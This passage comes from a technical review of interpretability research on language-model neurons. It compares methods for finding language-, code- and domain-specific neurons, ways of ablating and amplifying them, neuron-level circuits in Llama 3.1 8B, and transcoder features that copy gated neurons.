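The Rosetta neuron performed almost as well as the true labels. This is strong evidence that it detects JavaScript, because the score covers every token in a function, including those where the neuron is weakly active, and Dravid and colleagues had chosen the neuron using different text. But they tested only the best JavaScript candidate among the Rosetta neurons, and they did not ablate it to see whether Pythia's performance depends on it.

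The other neuron may be more informative, because it shows that two neurons with the same label from their top passages can behave very differently over all the text. Dravid and colleagues chose it by the same rule and from the same layer, and a language model had labelled its 20 strongest passages as JavaScript too. Yet it was hardly better than chance at finding JavaScript, and two of its three highest-scoring examples in the paper are PHP functions.

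### One neuron under both measures

The two studies can both be right about the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.10 in maths, code, history and biology, except that one maths token in 200 gives an activation of 5. Its average for maths is then

(199 × 0.10 + 5) / 200 = 0.1245

and its share for maths is 0.1245 / (0.1245 + 0.30), or about 29%. By Armstrong and colleagues' measure, it has almost no preference. But if it never gets close to 5 on other text, all 20 of its strongest passages are maths, and Dravid and colleagues would count every one of them towards the shift to maths. To pass a share of 60%, it would have to respond this strongly to about one maths token in 14.

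The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, as the third neuron in this table shows.

| Neuron | Activation on maths | Activation on the other three subjects | Share for maths | Strongest passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare detector | 0.10, but 5 on one token in 200 | 0.10 | 29% | Maths |
| Context neuron | 0.50 throughout | 0.10 | 62.5% | Maths |
| Context neuron with a rare second trigger | 0.50 throughout | 0.10, but 5 on one code token in 1,000 | 62% | Code |

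Looking for a high share finds neurons that stay active through one kind of text, like the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for French, while looking at top passages finds neurons that respond rarely but strongly. A model could easily have no neuron that stays active throughout maths but many that respond to particular things in it, such as a type of equation. Calling those "maths neurons" would be a bit misleading, because they don't respond to most maths.

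Weak activations greatly affect the share. In the first row, they make up most of the neuron's average, and ignoring activations below 1 would raise its share for maths from 29% to 100%. Ignoring them might also be a mistake, given what Dam and Gopalakrishnan found about closed gates.

The example shows only that the findings are compatible. No one has yet calculated both measures for the same neurons. Doing so would be fairly easy and would show how many of the neurons with low shares are rare detectors.

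### Whether separate tokens are the cause

Armstrong and colleagues think that groups of specialised neurons form only where different kinds of training text use different tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts different neurons from training on English. Questions about biology and physics use largely the same English words, so training on them adjusts the same neurons.

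This is plausible, but they compared only one set of languages with one set of subjects. Languages also differ in grammar, in their share of the training text, and in which tokens the model has to produce. Some categories of English text are much more distinctive than academic subjects. Patents, for example, have an unusual vocabulary, and the patent expert that Herbst and colleagues found promotes words such as "inventor". That expert is consistent with the theory, as are the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for types of document, but they suggest a gradual change rather than a sharp boundary between languages and everything else.

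Programming languages allow a finer comparison because some are very similar. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to each of 11 programming languages and English. They chose neurons that fired mainly on one or two languages, switched them off, and measured perplexity on every language. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons usually raised perplexity most on that language. The difference between that language and the others was much smaller for C# and Java, whose programs had representations closest to those of equivalent programs in other languages.

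That fits the theory, since similar languages have many tokens in common. But in CodeLlama 7B, the only clearly effective neurons were those for English. Java and Rust are as similar for CodeLlama as for Llama 3.1, apart from differences in how the two models split text into tokens. Kargaran and colleagues suspect the difference comes from CodeLlama's training, which was mostly on code. If so, the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data matter, as well as how distinct those kinds are.

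Evidence from Mixture-of-Experts models is also mixed. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), the developers of Mixtral found that its experts handled much the same mix of sources from the Pile, and concluded that routing follows syntax more than topic. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts often specialised in shallow features of syntax when the router chose them separately for each token. They were more likely to specialise in a subject when the router made one choice for a whole text. Feed-forward neurons also process one token at a time, which might lead them to specialise in token-level features too, although attention gives them information about the earlier text.

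Zhou and colleagues tested the role of tokens more directly in their six Mixture-of-Experts models. Two maths samples share more of their important neurons than a maths and a medical sample do. To check whether this is only because the domains use different words, they looked at only the tokens that occur in every domain. The difference largely remained, so an ordinary word seems to use different neurons in a medical text and a mathematical one. This doesn't rule out that distinctive tokens caused the neurons to specialise during training. A neuron might first learn to respond to medical terms, and later respond to every word near one because attention carries information from the term to those words.

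Zhou and colleagues also switched off the 10% of neurons that mattered most for each domain. Without its maths neurons, no model solved more than about 1% of the GSM8K problems, whereas switching off a random 10% lowered accuracy by at most 16 points on any task. But they tested each group only on its own domain, so the maths neurons might be just as important for medicine or law.

### Neurons chosen by their contribution

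The strongest evidence against the token explanation comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers collected 46 tasks that test language, formal reasoning (maths, logic and code), physical reasoning or social reasoning. They wrote each question in two versions with different answers, for example by changing one number in a sum, and scored each neuron by

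(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

where the gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. The score therefore estimates how much the neuron contributes to the answer. A neuron that is equally active in all English text can still score highly on sums alone if its activation changes when the numbers do, and Armstrong and colleagues' measure could miss it.

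For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with those from the altered version, and measured the loss of accuracy on every other task.

| Neurons for | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
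| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Shared vocabulary explains little of this. Grouping the tasks by the neurons they shared matched the four kinds with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by their words scored only 0.12, by one model's own token vectors 0.04, and by sentence vectors that capture meaning 0.39. In GPT-2, which failed almost all the reasoning tasks, the neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. The specialised neurons therefore seem to reflect what a model can do as well as the words it reads.

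The size of the effect depends on the method. Activations from the altered version push the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers used zeros instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2%, against 0.7% for other kinds of task. The loss within social reasoning was 1.5%, against 0.6%. Selectivity also falls as the groups of neurons get larger. In the same model, the loss within a kind was about 9 times the loss elsewhere for the top 0.1% of neurons, 4.7 times for the top 1%, and 2.6 times for the top 5%.

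Those last ratios are close to those Armstrong and colleagues found for academic subjects. Their groups contained 2% of the neurons, and their averages imply a ratio between 1.6 and 5.8. The two studies reach opposite conclusions, but their results don't look very different when both measure accuracy with groups of similar size. Subjects may also have a small core of selective neurons, whose effect would be diluted in groups of 2%. But kinds of reasoning are different from academic subjects, and questions about biology and history might require the same kinds of reasoning.

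Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, report neurons specific to law, maths and medicine in seven models. For each task, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient, then switched off the top 0.5%. In the two Qwen3 models, this ruined performance on nearly every task, whichever task was used to select the neurons. When they left on the neurons that ranked highly for all seven tasks, performance fell mainly on the task used for selection. Neurons for Chinese, American and Swiss law also overlapped more than most, which shared tokens can't easily explain because the exams were partly in different languages.

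However, their results may reflect the format of the answers more than the subject. On PIQA, a test with two options per question, accuracy fell to zero or close to it in most of the models, although guessing would give 50%. A model that had lost only its knowledge would still guess, so these models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Some of the models did badly even before Onami and colleagues switched anything off. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, scored 0.8% on PIQA. Their groups also include units from attention layers.

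Separate tokens are therefore a good explanation for neurons that stay active throughout a language, but probably not for every kind of specialisation. None of these studies changed the training text, which would be the most direct test. One could train two models on the same text, giving biology its own copy of the vocabulary in only one of them. If separate tokens create context neurons, only the model with the extra vocabulary should develop neurons that stay active throughout biology.

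## Whether a neuron that fires for a context is needed for it

A neuron can fire throughout German text even though the model predicts German just as well without it. Quirke and colleagues found this for most of the German neurons they tested, but the damage matrices of Armstrong and colleagues show that models need some neurons for particular languages. Studies of language neurons often reach conflicting conclusions, even about neurons chosen by the same method.

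### Choosing neurons by how often they fire

Much of this work uses language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a method from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran models over Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, with 100 million tokens per language, and recorded pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation was above zero. They then rescaled the shares to add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

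qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + p₇)

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ·log qₖ

A low score means the neuron fires mainly for one or two languages. For example, a neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores 0.75. A neuron that fires equally often in all seven scores log 7, or about 1.95. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, excluding any that didn't fire often in at least one language. For Llama 2 70B, this meant firing on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens.

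This gave about 23,000 neurons, mostly in the first and last few layers. Only 836 were for English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Setting a language's neurons to zero raised perplexity mainly in that language, although doing this for Chinese or Japanese also raised perplexity in the other. These two languages shared about a quarter of their neurons.

Tang and colleagues also had the model answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the results.

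| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

The language neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese rating by 0.96 and the French and Spanish ratings by slightly more, 1.00 and 1.02. The neurons therefore look less specific to one language when the model writes answers than in the perplexity results.

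Tang and colleagues then raised each language's neurons to their average activation in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. Quality ratings barely changed (4.16 to 4.28 for Indonesian and 3.70 to 3.57 for Vietnamese), which suggests that the neurons influence which language the model writes in more than the knowledge in its answers.

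### Choosing neurons by their contribution to the output

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that researchers should choose neurons by their contribution to the output. They work backwards from the model's output score, dividing it among the neurons of each layer while keeping the total constant. This gives every neuron a relevance for every text. They then select neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. A few extreme values are enough to produce high kurtosis, so this method favours neurons that matter a great deal for a few texts and could miss a neuron that contributes steadily to every Vietnamese sentence.

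They tested the method on Llama 2 7B in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, with a different multiple-choice test for each language.

| Neurons set to zero | English exam questions | Chinese exam questions | Vietnamese reading comprehension | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | – |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.333 |
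| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.475 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.078 |
| Random, "Chinese" | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 0.153 |

None of the three LAPE sets changed any result by more than 1.2 points. The English and Vietnamese CRANE sets did far more damage than random sets of the same size, so the method finds neurons that the model needs. It is less clear whether those neurons are specific to one language.

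All three tests have four options, so guessing would score 25%. With the Vietnamese neurons turned off, the model lost its whole 12-point lead over guessing in Vietnamese, but it also lost about half of its lead in English and two-thirds in Chinese. With the English neurons turned off, it lost about half of its lead in English and three-quarters in Vietnamese, so by this measure the English neurons mattered more for Vietnamese than for English.

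Le and Li also used a different test for each language, and only the Vietnamese test measures reading comprehension. Neurons that help with reading comprehension in any language would therefore look like Vietnamese neurons. That test is available in 122 language varieties, so Le and Li could have used it for all three languages.

The specificity score combines two quantities:

precision = target's loss / (target's loss + largest loss in another language)

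recall = target's loss / target's original score

The final score combines precision and recall with the F1 formula, which rewards large losses even when they aren't selective. If disabling a set of neurons lowered every language's score by the same number of points, and that was half of the target language's original score, precision, recall and the final score would all be 0.5. That is higher than the Vietnamese set's 0.475.

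The Chinese set lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese. Its score is below that of the random set in the table, but the three random sets scored 0.060, 0.127 and 0.153, so the difference could easily be noise. The result doesn't support the existence of specialised Chinese neurons, but it isn't evidence that the model has none. The Vietnamese set lowered accuracy in Chinese by 6.5 points, so accuracy in Chinese could have fallen further, and the method may have missed the neurons that matter for Chinese.

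Le and Li got a clearer result for Vietnamese when they switched off the same neurons in the chat version of the model. Accuracy fell by 12 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. But switching off the English neurons still hurt Vietnamese more than English. It lowered the ratings of written answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, by 3.8 points in Vietnamese and 2.0 in English.

### Why zero may not mean off

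Setting a neuron to zero is the obvious way to remove it in a ReLU model. But closed gates in a gated model usually output slightly negative values, so setting a neuron to zero there can increase its activation a little.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report a result that fits this explanation. They gave three models incomplete Indonesian sentences, changed the activations of the English LAPE neurons, and counted how often this made the English version of the answer more likely relative to the Indonesian one. Raising the activations did so in at least 94% of cases. Setting them to zero did so in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, although turning the neurons off should have had the opposite effect. Setting them to a low value (the 10th percentile) did so in only 5% to 34% of cases. The test counts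 even tiny shifts, so a small increase in activation could explain the result at zero.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that setting a neuron to zero doesn't truly turn it off. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer English questions about a passage, then tested it in other languages with several replacement values for the LAPE neurons. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

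| Test language | Unchanged | Average in that language | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 | 10 |
| Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 | 33 |

No replacement value is consistently the most harmful. Surprisingly, fixing the Chinese neurons at their average on Chinese text did more damage than zeroing them. A constant value, even a typical one, removes any information the neurons were adding about the current token. Many of the resulting answers were probably close to correct, since a score for partial overlap fell only from 77.5 to 62.8.

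The choice between zeros and averages as replacement values matters less in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two for units that respond to grammar. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at about 0.99 or higher in five of the seven models, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), where the researchers damaged weights instead of activations, setting them to zero or to the overall average also had nearly the same effect.

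Another option is to set the neuron to its average in the other languages. If a neuron averages 3 in French and 2 elsewhere, setting it to 2 removes the extra activation in French. Setting it to zero also removes the activation common to every language, and may give the neuron a value it never has in ordinary text.

### How many neurons, and compared with which others

Switching off too few neurons may have no visible effect, while switching off many may disable some that the model needs for everything. As Tang and colleagues selected more neurons, up to 10% of the total, switching off the French ones did more damage to French, but also to Spanish. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends varying the amount removed and comparing sets that do equal damage to the model overall, which would help distinguish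 the loss of a particular function from general deterioration. That distinction is also hard to make in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with noisy experts, because accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Comparing chosen neurons with random ones can show that the chosen ones are unusually important. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons, chosen for their link to grammar, changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it only 3.6% of the time. But random neurons are mostly inactive on any given token, so disabling almost any set of active neurons would have a larger effect. To show that the chosen neurons are specific to grammar, researchers would also need to compare them with equally active neurons chosen for something else.

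*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. The researchers set language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to their average values in the other languages. They then moved the same number of random neurons in each layer by the same number of standard deviations from their usual values. Changing the language neurons raised the loss by an average of 1.198 nats in the target language and 0.006 in the others. Changing the random neurons raised it by 0.013 in both the target language and the others, so the size of the change can't explain the damage.

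A neuron that contributes to the output in normal use may also appear unnecessary because other components make up for its loss. Suppose two neurons both detect French, and the next layer needs a signal from only one of them. Switching off either neuron alone has no effect, but switching off both makes the model fail to recognise French. Later layers can also compensate for damage, as they do when some attention heads are removed.

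### The same neurons on different tests

Four studies switched off LAPE neurons and measured the effect in the target language, with very different results.

| Study and model | Replacement | Test | Change in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Zero | Written answers, rated 1 to 10 | Down 1.0 to 1.8 points |
| Mondal and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Zero | Choosing one of three labels | Down 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points |
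| Mondal and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Zero | Answering from a passage | Down 9 to 23 percentage points |
| Le and Li, Llama 2 7B | Zero | Multiple choice | From 0.6 down to 1.1 up, in percentage points |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, Llama 3.1 8B | Average in other languages | Multiple-choice reading comprehension | Down 2.8 percentage points |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, Llama 3.1 8B | Average in other languages | School maths problems | Down 7.0 percentage points |

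Zeroing the neurons generally does more damage when the model has to write an answer than when it chooses from a list. This makes sense if many of the neurons help the model produce words in the right language. Perplexity is also sensitive to such neurons, because it depends on the probability of every word in a text. Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that zeroing the neurons does not reduce task performance much is true only of their label-choosing test.

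Sampling error may be another, simpler explanation for the small effect that Le and Li found for LAPE. On the reading test, Llama 3.1 lost about an eighth of its lead over guessing. The same proportional loss for Llama 2 7B in Vietnamese would be only 1.5 points, which their test could easily have missed because the standard error with 900 questions is about 1.6 points.

The selection method matters too. LAPE can't detect a neuron that fires equally often in every language but much more strongly in one. To find such neurons, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compares the full range of gate activations for each pair of languages:

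overlap = ∫ min(p(v), p′(v)) dv

Here p and p′ are the distributions of the activation v in two languages. An overlap of 1 means they are identical, and 0 means they share no values. The method is used to find neurons whose activation distributions in one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those in the rest.

This found English neurons that LAPE had missed. Switching off LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage, but switching off the new ones raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats. In the two models studied, 63% to 72% of the new ones had negative average activations on English, so they would rarely count as firing under the above-zero rule.

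It found hardly any neurons for Chinese alone, because most of the relevant neurons also responded to Japanese. Changing 232 neurons shared by the two languages raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Whether a model has "Chinese neurons" therefore depends partly on whether Japanese is in the comparison. But this can't explain CRANE's weak Chinese result, because Le and Li did not include Japanese, so the shared neurons would have counted as Chinese.

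### Whether a neuron contributes consistently

Firing alone is a poor guide to what a neuron adds, because two models can fire the same neurons and use them differently. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model to translate between English and four Indian languages. The copies activated largely the same neurons, but merging copies that translated into different languages badly damaged their translations.

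Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measure the contribution itself, and look for neurons that contribute consistently across many inputs. For each token, they take the direction d of the feed-forward layer's total output, scaled to length 1, and calculate

contribution of neuron j = aⱼ·(vⱼ·d)

The contributions add up to the length of the layer's output. A positive value means that the neuron pushes in the same direction as the layer as a whole, and a negative value means that it pushes against it. The neuron's score is roughly

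average contribution − 1.65 × standard deviation / √n

where n is the number of tokens. The second part is meant to penalise inconsistent neurons.

But this penalty measures uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as n grows. Suppose one neuron contributes 1 on every token, while another contributes 10 on one token in ten and nothing otherwise. Both average 1, but the second has a standard deviation of 3. The second neuron's penalty is about 0.5 after 100 tokens and 0.025 after 40,000. With enough text, RACE ranks neurons almost entirely by their average contribution, however unevenly that contribution is spread across tokens.

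The researchers ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B on one set of programming problems, excluded those that also ranked highly on ordinary text, and set the top 1% in each layer to zero. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 3.2% on the same problems and from 83.5% to 1.2% on a different programming test. It also fell by 9 and 12 points on two maths tests, but rose slightly on general knowledge. Zeroing these neurons therefore had a strong, selective effect, although the main results don't compare it with zeroing random neurons.

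A smaller experiment is harder to interpret. Switching off five feed-forward neurons per layer, without excluding those important for ordinary text, cut accuracy on the second programming test from 83.5% to zero, but on the first only from 82.3% to 74.3%. A model that could no longer program should have done badly on both tests. The model may instead have stopped giving answers in the form the second test requires.

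The researchers also looked for neurons that lead the model to use Python comprehensions (a compact way to build lists). Switching off ten neurons per layer reduced the number of solutions containing a comprehension from 55 to 16 on the first test and from 36 to 14 on the second. Most of the remaining solutions with comprehensions still worked, but this doesn't show whether the model could still solve the problems for which it had stopped using them.

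### Turning neurons up

Amplifying a neuron tests what effect it can have, whether or not the model normally needs it. Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified LAPE neurons for 18 languages in six models. In most cases this made answers in the chosen language more likely, but average accuracy in that language changed by no more than 1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points on two reasoning tests. Like the steering results from Tang and colleagues, this suggests that the neurons affect which language the model uses more than how well it reasons in that language.

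In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) tried to improve GPT-2 models on 12 tasks in maths, poetry, coding and logic. They selected neurons that were more active on a task than on neutral text and multiplied their outputs by 1.1 to 2.4, trying 2,016 settings per task. Amplification helped most where the model had originally given the correct answer a low probability. The average improvement was 28% on the five tasks where that probability was below 7%.

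These improvements are relative, and their practical effect is small. For the maths tasks, the original probabilities were between 0.3% and 2.6%, and even the largest improvement reported, 70%, would raise 2.6% only to 4.4%. Relative improvement also tends to be larger when the starting probability is low. If amplification multiplied the odds of the correct answer by 1.3 on every task, a probability of 1% would improve by about 30%, but a probability of 50% would improve by only 13%.

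The side effects are more informative about specialisation. Amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 lowered performance on poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers, since a change in layer 8 affects every later layer. That is plausible, but they did not report the effect of amplifying random neurons in layer 8, so the drop in poetry performance could come from disturbing an early layer, regardless of what the amplified neurons do.

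### Rare-token neurons that act together

If neurons share a job, testing them one at a time can miss how they work together. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) tested neurons in the last feed-forward layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in loss. About 1% of neurons had an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens, but no such group stood out for common tokens. Because the measure counts decreases in loss as well as increases, a neuron with a large effect is not necessarily needed to predict those tokens.

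The rare-token neurons tend to fire together. Capturing 95% of the variation in their activations took 0.72 to 0.81 independent directions per neuron, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for random groups. The researchers found no attention head dedicated to activating the rare-token neurons. Removing any single head had a small effect, while removing all the heads in a layer reduced the neurons' activation by 45% to 50%.

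They conclude that the neurons cooperate without forming a separate module, but their evidence against a separate module is weak. They linked neurons whose activations carried information about each other, then measured how clearly the network divided into clusters. The clustering score was higher for rare-token neurons (0.27 to 0.39) than for random neurons (0.15 to 0.19) in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

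The network also contained only the rare-token neurons. The score therefore measures whether these neurons divide into smaller clusters, so a single tightly connected module might score low. To test whether they are separate from the rest of the layer, the researchers would have to include the other neurons and compare links within the group with links to neurons outside it.

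## Whether neurons or learned features are the better unit

If neurons work together, as the rare-token neurons seem to, researchers must choose between studying individual neurons and studying learned features that summarise their combinations. For several years most of them chose features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the usual reasons. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In random samples of 100 features and 100 neurons, the features were also significantly easier to interpret on average.

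More recent studies suggest that such comparisons underrate neurons. The comparisons' results depend heavily on details of measurement, such as whether researchers include a neuron's weak activations.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a gated model. A circuit is a small set of model components, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Their components were neurons at particular token positions, so a neuron that mattered at two positions counted twice.

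The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the intact model − m with everything ablated)

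They then ablated the circuit and left the other neurons intact. The same formula then gives a score called completeness. Lower is better, because little of the behaviour should survive without the circuit. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

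Earlier circuit studies compared learned features with the entries of the layer's output vector, so they did not really test feed-forward neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons, and the output projection mixes their activations into 4,096 output entries. Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the activations before this projection instead of the output entries. The argument about rotated coordinates predicts this kind of difference, because the projection spreads each neuron's contribution over thousands of entries that have no meaning of their own.

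Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons until the researchers changed how they chose the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's gradient over several steps between its activation on the original sentence and its activation on an altered one. Their replacement, RelP, multiplies the change in activation by a single gradient, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* does. However, RelP calculates that gradient in a simplified version of the model, with the attention weights and other non-linear parts fixed at their values for the given sentence. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input, so tracing the input's effect through each reading counts the product twice. If the readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but the traced effects add up to 12. RelP therefore halves the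 gradient at each such product, so that the scores still add up to the model's output.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the autoencoder features. All the final tests used the original model, not the simplified one. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar.

This is good evidence that researchers don't need learned features to find a small set of components that controls a behaviour. But the task was easy, with four sentence templates, two possible answers and 40 test pairs for each template. The attention layers also kept working throughout. And although the neurons were few, the researchers needed about 100,000 of their connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

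A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. One neuron in the agreement circuit activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, but its automated description mentions words for qualities or categories. Another neuron's description is about chemical production.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to connect Dallas with Texas, and Texas with Austin. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens and manually excluded 12 that are active in almost any text, leaving 257. Using the automated descriptions by Choi and colleagues, they picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, "say a capital" and "say Austin".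 An earlier study had used learned features to find the same six groups in a different model.

To check the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "states". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

They tested one of the "say a capital" neurons, in layer 23, on 50 questions of this type. On most of the questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (from Austin to Texas, say) by multiplying the neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 2. That is a large effect for a single neuron, and it fits the idea that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital. A comparison with other influential neurons would have made the case stronger.

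The neurons match their group names only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are also a hand-picked 9% of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and that researchers need better descriptions of neurons and a principled way to group them.

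Their work on addition shows how a description can miss what a neuron does. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that separated the matching sums from the rest with a score of at least 0.9 (or at most 0.1 for neurons that count against the answer), where 0.5 is chance. The same search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 gave scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last-digit results are not just a product of searching many neurons. Yet the description of one neuron for answers ending in 7 is about years in discussions of US presidents. The years given as examples end in 7, but few people would have guessed the connection to addition from the description.

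### Two features in one gated neuron

Arora and colleagues listed each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain why this makes sense for gated models. As before, let g and u be a neuron's two vectors of input weights, and v its output vector. Nearly all of a neuron's large activations occur when the gate reading g·x is clearly positive. Swish then changes it very little, so the activation is roughly a product, which one can rewrite as a difference of two squares:

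a ≈ (g·x)·(u·x) = ¼·[((u + g)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

Since the gate reading also has to be positive, a large positive activation requires a stream vector along u + g, and a large negative one requires a vector along g − u. If both readings are 3, the activation is (6² − 0²)/4 = 9. If the gate reading is 3 and the other is −3, it is (0² − 6²)/4 = −9. Since g and u are roughly perpendicular in these models, u + g and g − u are usually close to perpendicular as well. The neuron adds v to the stream when its activation is positive and subtracts v when it is negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as two features with opposite outputs.

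This could explain some apparent polysemanticity. A neuron that fires positively for one thing and negatively for an unrelated thing looks incoherent if researchers rank its activations by absolute size, but each sign might have a clear meaning. But the method excludes activations that occur when the gate is closed. For the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied, those activations made its connection with "again" obvious.

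### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features are copies of neurons, even though training doesn't tie the features to the layer's neurons. A feature counts as a copy if its input weights have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with u + g or g − u, and its output direction meets the same threshold with v or −v for the same neuron. Such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, where the residual stream has 2,560 entries, a random direction's highest cosine similarity with any of a layer's 20,480 neuron directions would typically be under 0.1.

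The table gives the results for the smallest-sparsity transcoders of the Gemma 3 family, which all have 262,144 features. The averages in the last two columns use the stricter cutoff of 0.7.

| Model | Copies as a share of features, two-thirds through | Copies as a share of activations, two-thirds through | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
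| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Copies make up most of the activity two-thirds of the way through the model because they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In Gemma 3 4B, they are almost absent from the earliest layers, though not from the first half as a whole. In 2 of the 13 transcoders, copies are more common in the first half than in the second.

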